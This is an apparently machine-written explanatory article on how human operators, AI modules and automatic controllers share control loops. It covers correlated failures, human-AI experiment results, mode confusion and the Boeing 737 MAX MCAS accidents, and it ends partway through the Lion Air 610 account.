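# Trustworthiness of control loops shared by human operators, AI modules and automated controllers

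## The three controllers and how they are connected

A control loop is a closed circuit of sensing, deciding and acting that keeps a physical process close to a desired state. For decades the two kinds of controller were people and automatic devices that follow fixed rules. Aircraft, cars, power grids, process plants and medical devices increasingly contain a third kind, an AI module, which is a learned or generative component that recommends an action, makes a decision or sets a target. The trustworthiness of the combined loop is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on it for a stated task under stated conditions. It needs separate study because the loop can fail even when the person, the AI module and the automatic controller each meet their specifications. The subject draws on control engineering, safety engineering and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

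### Feedback and the four parts of the loop

Cruise control is the usual first example. The driver chooses a speed, a sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller compares the two and adjusts the throttle. Teaching slides from the University of Illinois reduce feedback to these steps: measure, compare, act. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, labels the desired speed r, the measured speed v and the throttle u, and treats the slope of the road as the main disturbance. The simplest rule makes the throttle proportional to the gap:

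u = k(r − v), where k is a fixed number.

On a hill the car slows, the gap between its speed and the desired speed r widens, and the controller opens the throttle, even though it does not measure the hill. With this rule alone, the speed settles a little below r, because the throttle would close if the gap reached zero. Practical controllers therefore add a term that grows as long as the gap lasts. The alternative is open-loop control, which computes a throttle setting in advance from the desired speed, so the car runs at the wrong speed whenever the computation leaves out a slope or a heavy load.

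A textbook page at Caltech defines feedback more broadly, as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems that influence each other. By that definition, the driver is also one of the coupled systems, because the car's behaviour changes what the driver does next.

Suppose the car also has a camera and a learned classifier that reads speed-limit signs and passes each limit to the cruise control as a new target. In this loop, the moving car is the controlled process, the cruise control is the automatic controller, the sign reader is the AI module and the driver is the operator.

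| From | To | What passes | In the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | All three controllers | Measurements | Speed signal, camera image, the view through the windscreen |
| AI module | Operator | Recommendations, alarms, requests for help | "Limit 80" on the display |
| AI module | Automatic controller | Targets | New set speed of 80 km/h |
| Operator | AI module | Settings, acceptance or refusal | Driver switches sign reading off |
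| Operator | Automatic controller | Targets, overrides | Driver sets 70 km/h, or cancels |
| Automatic controller | Operator and AI module | Status, alarms | "Cruise active", or a fault light |
| Automatic controller | Controlled process | Commands | Throttle position |
| Operator | Controlled process | Direct action | Brake pedal |

In some designs a safety filter, a component that checks each command before it takes effect, sits on the path to the process.

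Every controller in the table acts on what it takes to be true. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of slides on a hazard analysis method, shows a controller as containing a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's beliefs, which it forms from feedback and other information, and the control algorithm selects an action given those beliefs. According to Thomas's *STPA intro*, the process model holds the current state of the process, the ways that state can change and the required relationships among its variables. The field uses "belief" for both people and machines, though a machine's belief is only a stored estimate. With three controllers in one loop, each process model also has to cover the other two controllers. A driver with a correct picture of the road can still be wrong about the car, for example by thinking the set speed is 80 when the sign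 reader has just changed it to 120.

A later edition of the same slides, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), places the human operator at the top, automated controllers below and the physical process at the bottom, in order of control and authority. Authority here means the power to issue a command that takes effect. An AI module has no fixed place in this order. The sign reader is between the driver and the cruise control if it sets targets, and off to one side if it only displays the limit. Responsibility, which means being answerable for the outcome, can lie elsewhere. For example, the driver pays the speeding fine even if the sign reader has authority over the set speed.

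The operating conditions, often called the operational design domain, are the situations for which engineers designed and assessed the loop. For the sign reader, they might include standard signs in daylight but exclude signs covered by snow.

### Supervisory control

In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan studied the control of a remote robot and gave an influential account of how a person can direct a partly independent machine. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes their idea, called supervisory control. The human supervisor set intermediate goals, and the robot had to reach only some goals independently, so it did not need to be fully autonomous. The fast feedback runs inside the machine, so a slow link to the operator delays only the next instruction.

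A text hosted by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. A driver with ordinary cruise control does all six without much thought. The sign reader takes over part of the programming by entering the target speed, but it makes diagnosis harder for the driver. An odd set speed may come from a dirty camera, a misread sign, a sign meant for lorries or a new limit the driver missed.

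Sheridan and Verplank, quoted by Abbink and colleagues, distinguished two ways of dividing the work. People and computers share control when both are active at the same time, and trade control when they are active at different times. Aviation is one of the best-known examples of traded control, with trained operators backing up the automation.

### Four common arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. The Hypotension Prediction Index, in hospital use in 2025, uses a patient's arterial pressure waveform to estimate how likely their blood pressure is to fall dangerously low in the next few minutes. The anaesthetist decides whether to give a drug, and an infusion pump holds the rate the anaesthetist sets. The AI's advice has no effect until a person acts on it, so the protection depends on how well that person can judge the advice. Damm, Hess and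 colleagues (2024) warn in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* that a wrong automatic diagnosis can easily lead to a fatal treatment unless experts can understand and question its basis.

In other systems, the AI commands and the person monitors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on sale in 2025, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car carries out the AI's commands, so the driver has to notice an error in time to correct it.

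An AI module can also act alone and send a person a question when it is uncertain. Waymo's driverless taxis, which carried paying passengers in several US cities in 2025, can query remote staff about a confusing scene while continuing to drive themselves. The person does not have to monitor continuously, but the arrangement depends on the module detecting its own uncertainty, because it sends no question when it is confidently wrong. Damm and colleagues give a hypothetical case that also depends on the car's estimate of the driver's state. A car in heavy rain at night prompts its driver to double-check for a person on the pavement, and the request makes sense only if the car is right that the driver is alert and already scanning that area.

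Finally, a person and a machine can steer together. Lane-keeping assistance, common on new cars in 2025, can add a light torque to the steering wheel, which the driver feels and can overpower. Abbink and colleagues reserve the term "shared control" for arrangements like this, in which a person and a robot interact continuously in one cycle of perception and action, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. Their definition excludes traded control. It also excludes decision support, which serves only perception, and stability systems that act faster than any human could, because the person could not do that task alone.

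Engineers build such joint steering in two ways. Input mixing blends two commands into one, in the simplest case as

u = a·u_person + (1 − a)·u_machine, with a between 0 and 1.

Haptic shared control lets the human and the machine push on the same wheel or stick, so they negotiate through force. Abbink and colleagues propose as a design rule that each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, before the result shows in the vehicle's motion. A torque on the wheel satisfies this rule, but a pure blend does so only if the designer adds another signal, because otherwise the driver learns of the machine's share only when the car turns more or less than expected. Abbink and colleagues were among many researchers who hoped that shared control would solve the known problems of traded control, but they conceded in 2018 that solid evidence was lacking, partly because studies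 had usually compared shared control with manual control.

Few products use only one arrangement. A car may apply lane-keeping torque on a country road, take over the steering on a motorway and return it to the same driver at the exit, all within half an hour.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are distinct, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the machine will do well. Reliance is behaviour, how the operator accepts, checks or overrides the machine's output. An operator can have either without the other. An overloaded nurse may accept every recommendation from a device she distrusts, and a pilot who thinks highly of the autopilot may fly by hand for practice. Trustworthiness is a property of the loop and has to be shown by evidence, so an outsider can learn little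 about it from the operator's trust or reliance.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, treats trustworthiness as an end-to-end property of a deployed system, which no single model, component or benchmark score can establish. It ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular system configuration, set of tasks, physical embodiment, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. The authority structure is notable because changing it creates a different loop, even when every device stays the same. If a hospital changes who may override a pump, for example, the old evidence may no longer apply.

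Damm and colleagues instead call a system trustworthy if its actions and their outcomes are continuously consistent with its higher-level goals. This describes what one would want from a system, but an operator or regulator has to decide whether to trust it before the outcomes are known. The definition based on evidence is more useful for that decision.

### What a complete description has to contain

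A diagram of four boxes and their arrows leaves out most of what can go wrong between the boxes. Damm and colleagues aim to provide a fuller reference architecture, a template that designers fill in for a particular system. They describe each participant, human or machine, from its own point of view as an "ego system", and treat everything else, including the other participants, as its environment. Alongside this view they include the ground truth, which is the state of that environment as an omniscient observer would see it.

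Beliefs and ground truth never match perfectly. Radar waves bounce off tunnel walls and produce ghost objects, tired people miss things, messages arrive late, and an aircraft whose model has no entry for volcanic ash may classify an ash cloud as hail. The architecture therefore demands a bounded error. If x is the true value of some relevant quantity and b is the belief about it, then

|b − x| ≤ ε

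has to hold within a fixed time λ, and both ε and λ depend on the goal. Parking needs a tighter ε on distance than route planning does. The architecture further attaches a confidence level to each belief, and it covers beliefs about beliefs. In one of its examples a firefighter leaves a floor because he believes that a colleague has taken on the search of it. If he is wrong about the colleague, nobody searches the rest.

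Participants also have goals ranked by priority, capabilities, a state of health and a role, and a change of role alters the other attributes. In another example, a surgeon who leaves for an emergency delegates the lead to a colleague, who gains authority and privileged access to the patient's data. The colleague loses that access when he goes off duty. Authority can also pass to a machine. For example, a car that enters a controlled highway signs an electronic contract allowing the control centre to change the car's goals temporarily. Neither example describes a deployed system.

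The companion paper, *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024), applies the scheme to a recorded flight-simulator session without AI. Three pilots of a Boeing 727 climb from 19,000 feet towards 33,000. The analysis treats the autopilot as a fourth participant and gives all four the same seven layers.

| Layer | Pilots | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
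| Values | Aviation rules, airline procedures | Values and rules from its designers |
| Reflection | Reading messages back, comparing notes | Comparing redundant sensors |
| High-level plan | Reach 33,000 feet | Climb to the altitude in its settings |
| Strategy | Tasks according to role | Hold heading, climb at a steady rate |
| Manoeuvre | Call the ground, set the altitude alerter, push the thrust levers | Adjust the climb; yield to manual input, then re-engage |
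| Reflex | Trained responses on radio and yoke | Keep speed, altitude and heading |
| Health and integrity | Fitness to fly, covering for a colleague's slips | Diagnostics, backup instruments, cybersecurity |

The captain asks air traffic control for permission to climb and is given a new radio frequency, which he is unsure of. The first officer glances at him, sees that he is puzzled and supplies the number, although the radio is not his job. Air traffic control then clears the climb and tells the crew to hurry it. The captain misses the last part, and the first officer repeats it. The second officer pushes the thrust levers forward. In Bengler and colleagues' analysis, that push makes the autopilot's belief in a steady, energy-efficient climb false. The autopilot has no access to the glances and half-sentences that keep the captain informed, and can detect the change only through the controls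 and its sensors.

A list of the signals in that cockpit would not have been enough to find the gap. Bengler and colleagues ask designers to specify, for each class of message and each layer:

- its criticality, the risk to the team's goals if the receiver never perceives it;
- its time stability, the longest period before the sender has to transmit an updated value;
- its deadline, measured from the moment of sending to the moment of perception.

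A sender that passes on a belief must also state the belief's confidence and precision, and the quality of those estimates must match the criticality. The deadline is the hardest requirement to meet, because an alarm that lights up on time still misses the deadline if nobody sees it.

The architecture is a way of describing loops, and neither paper tests whether designers who use it build safer ones. Its central requirement refers to an omniscient observer, which is possible in a simulator but not in a working aircraft. Bengler and colleagues also assume that the people in the loop are professionals or semi-professionals who have learned the machine's capabilities and limits. This assumption fits a flight crew well, but it fits a driver who has just bought a car with lane-keeping much less well.

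## Why reliable parts do not guarantee a reliable loop

The test results for any component depend on assumptions about the rest of the loop, including the people in it. An engineer who tests an alarm assumes that somebody will respond to it, and an instructor who trains operators assumes that the alarm will work in service roughly as it did in the simulator. Such assumptions are unavoidable, because a test of one part has to leave out the others or simulate them. They lead to the main argument against judging a loop by its parts:

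1. Engineers assess each part under assumptions about the other parts.
2. Connecting the parts changes the inputs that each one receives, and people work differently once they have a machine beside them.
3. Some assumptions that held during the tests therefore stop holding.
4. A specification covers only what a part does while its assumptions hold, so every part can still meet its specification when the loop fails.

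Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that methods that look for broken components have worked well in systems that behave mostly deterministically and do not learn. They argue that with AI in the control hierarchy, risk can arise even when every component does what its designers intended. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) give an example in *Human-AI Safety*. A child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and it recommends using a bowl. The advice is harmless in itself, but the child may choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. Nobody could find this hazard by examining the advice alone, because it depends on what the child does next.

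### When two controllers miss the same hazard

Take a train with an AI module that scans the track for obstacles and alerts the driver, who is also looking out. The figures here are invented. In separate tests, the AI misses 1 obstacle in 100, and the driver, working alone, misses 1 in 20. An obstacle goes unnoticed only when both miss it, so

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(driver misses, given that the AI has missed).

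Suppose an AI misses 1 obstacle in 100 and a driver, tested without the AI, misses 1 in 20. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1 obstacle in 2,000. But if the driver has come to rely on the AI's alerts and catches only 40% of the obstacles that the AI misses, together they miss 1 in 167, which is twelve times worse. The AI still misses 1 in 100, and the driver might still miss only 1 in 20 if tested again without it.

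The separate miss rates do not determine the joint rate. With a miss rate of 1 in 100 for the AI and 1 in 20 for the driver, the joint rate can be anywhere from zero, if the driver catches everything the AI misses, to 1 in 100, if the driver catches none of it.

Misses can also coincide when neither party influences the other, because some obstacles are hard for everyone to see. Suppose one obstacle in ten appears in fog. The AI misses 10% of those and the driver misses half, while both catch everything in clear weather. Their average miss rates are again 1 in 100 and 1 in 20, yet together they miss 1 obstacle in 200. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, write the general relation as

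P(both miss) = p_machine · p_person + cov(p_machine, p_person),

where the covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person. In the fog example the product is 0.0005 and the covariance is 0.0045, so nine tenths of the risk is in the term that separate average rates leave out. A negative covariance would mean that each tends to catch what the other misses. Separate human teams show the same effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls Knight and Leveson's finding that teams working independently make correlated mistakes, which Eckhardt and Lee attributed to inputs that are hard for everyone.

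Strigini and colleagues were studying breast screening, where a computer aid marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. Multiplying separate figures would be valid there under two conditions: each part performs the same alone as in combination, and the failures are independent. They doubted the first condition, since a reader may judge a feature differently depending on whether the reader or the aid found it, and they did not expect the second to hold. Their more general formula needs two measurements of the person, one for cases where the machine succeeds and one for cases where it fails:

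P(loop fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds) · P(machine succeeds) + P(person fails | machine fails) · P(machine fails).

The first term, which covers correct alerts that the train driver dismisses, is easy to forget. If the driver also dismisses 1 correct alert in 100, this term adds 0.0099 to the earlier 0.006, and the loop misses 1 obstacle in 63. An AI that could apply the brakes by itself would miss only 1 in 100.

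*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined how readers perform when the aid fails. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the aid's output beside them. Thirty of the sets showed cancer, and the aid had failed to mark 20 of those cancers correctly. On average, the readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the films were simply difficult, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the aid. These readers caught significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for the ones the aid had missed. The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first result, so they could not assign readers at random. They had also chosen cases on which the aid failed about twice as often as in the trial the readers knew, and had tried not to make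 this obvious.

More recent data let us separate shared difficulty from the AI's influence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first, then saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one study, participants judged possible bleeding in short endoscopy videos. By the published counts, their first answers were wrong in 27% of all judgements, but in 43% of those where the AI was also wrong. The AI's influence cannot explain that gap, because participants had not yet seen its answer. After they saw it, the share of wrong decisions in the same cases rose to 51%. The AI was simulated, so the gap between 27% and 43% depends partly on where the experimenters placed its errors.

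An average can hide this influence. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid. The aid helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal films and hindered those who were better at it, but its average effect was not significant.

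*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a modest AI can greatly reduce joint failures if its errors correlate only weakly with the person's. If a person finds 80% of hazards, an AI finds 70% and their misses are independent, 6% go uncaught, compared with 20% for the person alone. Whether the correlation is weak depends on the cases. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) treats independence as particularly plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are few and mostly random, and notes that the result can change substantially if person and model share systematic weaknesses. Independence on easy cases does little for safety, because hard cases cause most of the trouble. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sensibly proposes measuring how independent a given person is from a given machine, and adds that a badly organised review can easily destroy that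 independence.

### A sensor shared by the AI and the interlock

Designers often add an interlock, a simple automatic device that blocks or stops an action when a measurement passes a fixed limit, so that safety does not depend on the AI. On the train, an interlock might apply the brakes whenever the radar measures an object within stopping distance. Suppose the interlock fails to react to 1 obstacle in 1,000, while the AI misses 1 in 100 as before. If their failures are independent, 1 obstacle in 100,000 would get past both.

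Now suppose that half of the interlock's failures occur because heavy rain blinds the radar, and that the AI takes its data from the same radar. Both then fail together in about 1 case in 2,000, which is fifty times the product of their separate failure rates. Engineers would miss this in a bench test that fed the interlock correct distances, because the interlock brakes when it should if the distance is correct. The dependence comes entirely from the shared radar, since the interlock has no information about the AI and so cannot rely on it.

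The driver's display may also use the same radar, in which case all three controllers have the same wrong evidence that the track is clear. Seeing the AI agree may even make the driver more confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake as correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent evidence and so counts the overlapping information twice. In the model, the mistake does no harm when there is no overlap.

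*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports a simulation in which a common fault almost completely defeated redundancy, although it tested AI reviewers and involved no physical process. A two-out-of-three vote among the reviewers failed on 0.4% of 450 unsafe tasks under normal conditions and on 99.6% when they shared a faulty observation. A fault in a shared tool raised failures to 98%. These high rates apply only when the fault is present, so the risk in service also depends on how often such faults occur.

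### What experiments with people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

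Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One research team ran the same design on different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

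The type of task also mattered. Combinations underperformed on decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating content, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on few results and was not significantly different from zero. Neither the AI's explanations nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference.

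The overall loss in this data set was not stable over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. The review also dealt mainly with AI that predates today's generative models. Its successor, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with it. Across 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, the average gain over people alone was 0.53. Across the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The shortfall therefore persists with generative AI, though peer-reviewed experiments inevitably lag behind the models in use.

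*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which only three of the experiments in the 2024 review had tried. Explanations were now also associated with larger gains over people alone. These comparisons are exploratory and cannot establish cause. The details are also provisional, because AI agents searched for studies, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

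Campagner and colleagues help to explain why the stronger party matters. In their seven clinical studies the combination beat both the clinicians and the AI only three times. In those three the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was ahead. Their condition for beating the AI is simple if one ignores the rare cases where the final decision departs from an answer that both shared:

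P(person overrides a wrong AI answer) > P(person overrides a right AI answer),

where both overrides leave the person's own answer standing, correct in the first case and wrong in the second. In the bleeding study there were 410 overrides that rescued the decision and 649 that spoiled it.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes human correction, but their counts fit a different explanation at least as well. In all four studies where the combination failed to beat the AI, the shortfall came mostly from clinicians rejecting good advice. They kept a wrong answer against correct advice far more often than they gave up a right answer for bad advice (649 cases versus 75 in the bleeding study). Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may have encouraged this. Alberdi and colleagues' readers, who had the aid's output for every case, seem to have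 suffered more from its omissions. The order in which a person and a machine answer is therefore part of the loop's design, even though it appears in neither one's specification.

### From decision tasks to physical control

The effect sizes transfer poorly to aircraft or infusion pumps, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That arrangement is closer to an anaesthetist using the Hypotension Prediction Index than to a driver supervising automated steering, where the AI's commands take effect by default.

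Most decision experiments also present separate cases, so a wrong answer to one does not change the next. In a control loop, however, each action changes what comes after it. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a car approaching stopped traffic. Accelerating does not cause a collision immediately, but a few seconds later braking may no longer prevent one. Most accuracy tests would still count a correct decision as correct if it came too late.

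Hazards are usually much rarer in real use than in trials. In breast screening, fewer than 1% of people screened have cancer. Trials include a far higher share so that they can be kept short, and Strigini and colleagues warn that this may change how readers perform. Train drivers meet obstacles even more rarely. Average accuracy is also a poor guide when a few errors cause most of the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping a person in the process can be right, even if it lowers the average score, when that person prevents rare but very harmful mistakes.

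The separate scores of a person and an AI do not determine their joint score, or even whether combining them is an improvement. The experiments provide weaker evidence about loops that also include an automatic controller, because they compare only people, AI and the two together.

### Assurance by parts and assurance of the whole

Testing components separately is still useful. Engineers can examine an interlock with a few inputs and a fixed rule almost completely, and a manufacturer can reuse a certified sensor in many vehicles without testing it from scratch. Separate tests also help to locate the fault when something fails. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) attributes the reliability of traditional systems to provable properties and known limits, which AI components lack. He also describes the autonomous vehicle industry's gradual move from its early single end-to-end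 systems to modular designs, whose behaviour is easier to understand as a composition of functions.

Testing only the whole loop is not a realistic alternative. Sifakis puts the failure rate needed for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he considers impossible to achieve with current AI components. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million failure-free hours, and a significant software change could mean starting again. Strigini and colleagues give another reason to analyse components separately. A trial that compares results with and without an aid describes only the cases and readers in that trial, whereas a model built from components can predict results for a different mix of cases or an improved aid. Their model still needs the person's failure rate when the machine fails, which must be measured with both present.

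Engineers can validly assess a loop part by part if they have written down every assumption and check each one at integration. Formal contracts between components are one way to do this, but many of the checks are ordinary engineering. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that a claim to detect a person on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999% refers to an expected operating environment. An integrator who wants to use the detector on another line can compare that line's weather, lighting and train speeds with those of the expected environment. The integrator can also trace the wiring to check whether components share a radar, because engineers can validly estimate causes of failure separately only if the causes are independent.

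Systems engineers reply that some of the assumptions concern human behaviour, which no component supplier controls. The supplier of the obstacle detector can write in the manual that the driver must remain attentive, but cannot ensure that the driver does. The detector may even make the driver less attentive. Suppose it misses 1 obstacle in 100 and a careful driver catches 80% of those, so that 1 in 500 gets past both. The supplier then halves the detector's misses to 1 in 200. If drivers respond by relying on it more, and catch only 40% of what it misses, 1 obstacle in 333 gets through, so the loop is less safe even though the detector has improved.

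Bajcsy and Fisac show why it is hard to write human behaviour into a specification. Operating conditions can include assumptions about behaviour. In aircraft collision avoidance, these assumptions are limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack, which hold whatever the pilot intends. No comparable physical limit applies to what a driver will fail to notice. Engineers can assume the worst, which tends to make the machine too cautious to be useful, or rely on a model that predicts human actions, in which case any guarantee depends on the model. Bajcsy and Fisac regard assurance under general, context-aware models of people as an open problem.

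Robots that touch people raise the same difficulty. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note that guarantees about contact forces depend on the models of contact and injury behind them. They tie safety claims to a stated task and environment, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* does, and also ask for the intended users and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. Stating these conditions tells a buyer what to check, though it does not make the assumptions true.

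Whole-system methods also have gaps. Barrett and colleagues use STPA, a hazard analysis method that examines interactions between controllers as well as component faults. But they apply it to a simple control structure and say they have not fully addressed some cases, including hybrid human-AI controllers. A trial of the complete loop covers only the people who took part and the version of the software they used.

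The organisation that runs the loop can best check the assumptions about people, because it decides their training, staffing and procedures. A rail company could run simulator sessions in which the AI fails to report some obstacles, and count how many of those its drivers catch. It would have to repeat the test whenever an update changed what the AI misses.

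## When operator, AI and controller hold different pictures of the situation

Engineers write some assumptions about a control loop into its specification before it runs. Each controller holds others in its process model, which it updates as the loop runs. The loop can fail when these models don't match the process or each other, even if each controller responds sensibly given its own model.

### How each controller forms its picture

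An automatic controller usually keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new measurement:

b_new = b + k(z − b),

where b is the estimate, z is the measurement and k is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose the true value x is steady and the sensor always reads β too high. The estimate then settles at x + β. The gap z − b, which is the only sign of trouble in this rule, shrinks to zero. A second sensor would show that something is wrong, though not which sensor to believe. A third allows a majority vote, which works unless two sensors fail for the same reason.

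An AI module computes its output from its current inputs, and sometimes from a short history, using weights set during training. Its picture of the situation contains only the information in those inputs. For example, a camera-based sign reader cannot account for roadworks that the driver heard about on the radio.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, describes the operator's picture using Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness. People perceive the relevant elements, work out what they mean for their goals and project what will happen next. This takes attention, so an operator busy with one display keeps an older belief about the others. Beliefs about the machine come largely from manuals and training. If those leave out a function, the operator has to infer it from the machine's behaviour.

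### Mode confusion and automation surprise

A mode is a state that determines how a machine responds to a given input. In mode confusion, the operator believes that the machine is in one mode when it is in another. Take a car whose cruise control also brakes for traffic ahead:

1. The cruise control holds 100 km/h on a gentle descent.
2. Another car merges, and the driver taps the brake to make room. The tap puts the cruise control on standby. An icon turns from green to grey, but the driver is watching the other car.
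3. The slope keeps the speed near 100 km/h, and the driver still believes that the cruise control is on.
4. A queue appears ahead. The driver waits for the car to brake, and it does not.

The mode confusion starts at step 2. It lasts through step 3 because the car moves the same way in both modes, so watching the road gives the driver no reason to doubt their belief about the mode. At step 4 the driver experiences an automation surprise, meaning that the machine does something unexpected or, as here, fails to do something expected, even though nothing in the car is broken. A sound when the mode changes would help. Analysts can also search a formal model of the car for states that allow this confusion before anyone drives it.

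Automation surprise does not always involve mode confusion. A driver may know that the cruise control is on and still be startled when the car accelerates because a slower car ahead has turned off the road.

Mode confusion has also contributed to serious accidents on systems without AI. In October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* ran aground on a reef off Samoa and sank the next day. An official inquiry concluded that the bridge crew had not realised the autopilot was on.

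### Lost uncertainty and hidden intentions

An AI module's uncertainty can be lost before its output reaches the operator and the automated controller. Suppose a car's sign reader gives a 52% probability to a speed limit of 80 and 46% to 60. The display shows 80, just as it would at 99%. The cruise control also receives only 80, because its input accepts a single number. The driver and the cruise control then both act as if the limit were certainly 80, although 60 was almost as likely.

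Suppose the module reads 900 signs with 99% confidence and 100 signs with 60% confidence, and these percentages match how often it is right. It will misread about 49 signs, 40 of them among the 100 uncertain ones. A driver who knows which readings are uncertain can find those 40 errors by checking those 100 signs, while a driver who doesn't know and checks 100 signs at random would find about 5. This advantage depends on the percentages being accurate and the driver having time to check.

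The machine, in turn, often has no measurement of what the operator intends. A lane-keeping system measures torque on the steering wheel and the car's position in the lane. A drowsy driver drifting towards the line can produce the same measurements as an alert driver making room for a cyclist. Steering the car back helps the drowsy driver but endangers the cyclist. Designers often treat the turn indicator as a sign of intention, but drivers seldom signal before avoiding a pothole. The autopilot in the Boeing 727 session likewise had no access to the request to hurry the climb.

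### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a false sensor reading activated an automatic controller, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) uses MCAS as an example of conflict between people and AI, but the paper's definition of AI includes ordinary control systems. MCAS followed fixed rules and had no learned or generative component.

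The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to KNKT, Boeing needed MCAS to get the MAX certified and to make it handle enough like the earlier model that pilots would need no simulator training.

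The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, sets out how MCAS originally worked:

- It was active only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted.
- It trimmed the nose down when the angle from one sensor exceeded a threshold, although the aircraft had two sensors.
- Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel.
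- If the measured angle was still high five seconds after a pilot had used the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

A pilot who repeatedly trimmed the nose up was giving strong evidence that something was wrong, but under the last rule MCAS responded to each correction only by waiting five seconds.

#### The faulty sensor and the missing alert

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air aircraft with one that had an error of about 21°. A later test by Boeing and the NTSB showed that the installation check should have caught such an error, and KNKT could not confirm that the engineer's check had succeeded.

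The false angle also affected other systems. On the next flight, it activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the left and right instruments disagreed on airspeed and altitude. The most informative alert, AOA DISAGREE, did not appear. Boeing's certified design included it on every aircraft, but a software error restricted it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing found the error after the MAX had entered service, judged that it was not a safety issue, and scheduled the fix for a later software update.

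The crew on that flight kept control. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain decided that the stabiliser was running away and disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he switched it back on a few minutes later, the movements returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again for the rest of the flight. He then reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. KNKT believes that the crew would most likely have reported an AOA DISAGREE alert if one had appeared, and that the matching maintenance task would have exposed the faulty sensor.

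#### Lion Air flight 610

The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning with a different crew. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the airspeed and altitude alerts followed. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the figure on the radar screen came from the aircraft's own transmission, so it was not an independent check and could not show which altimeter was wrong.

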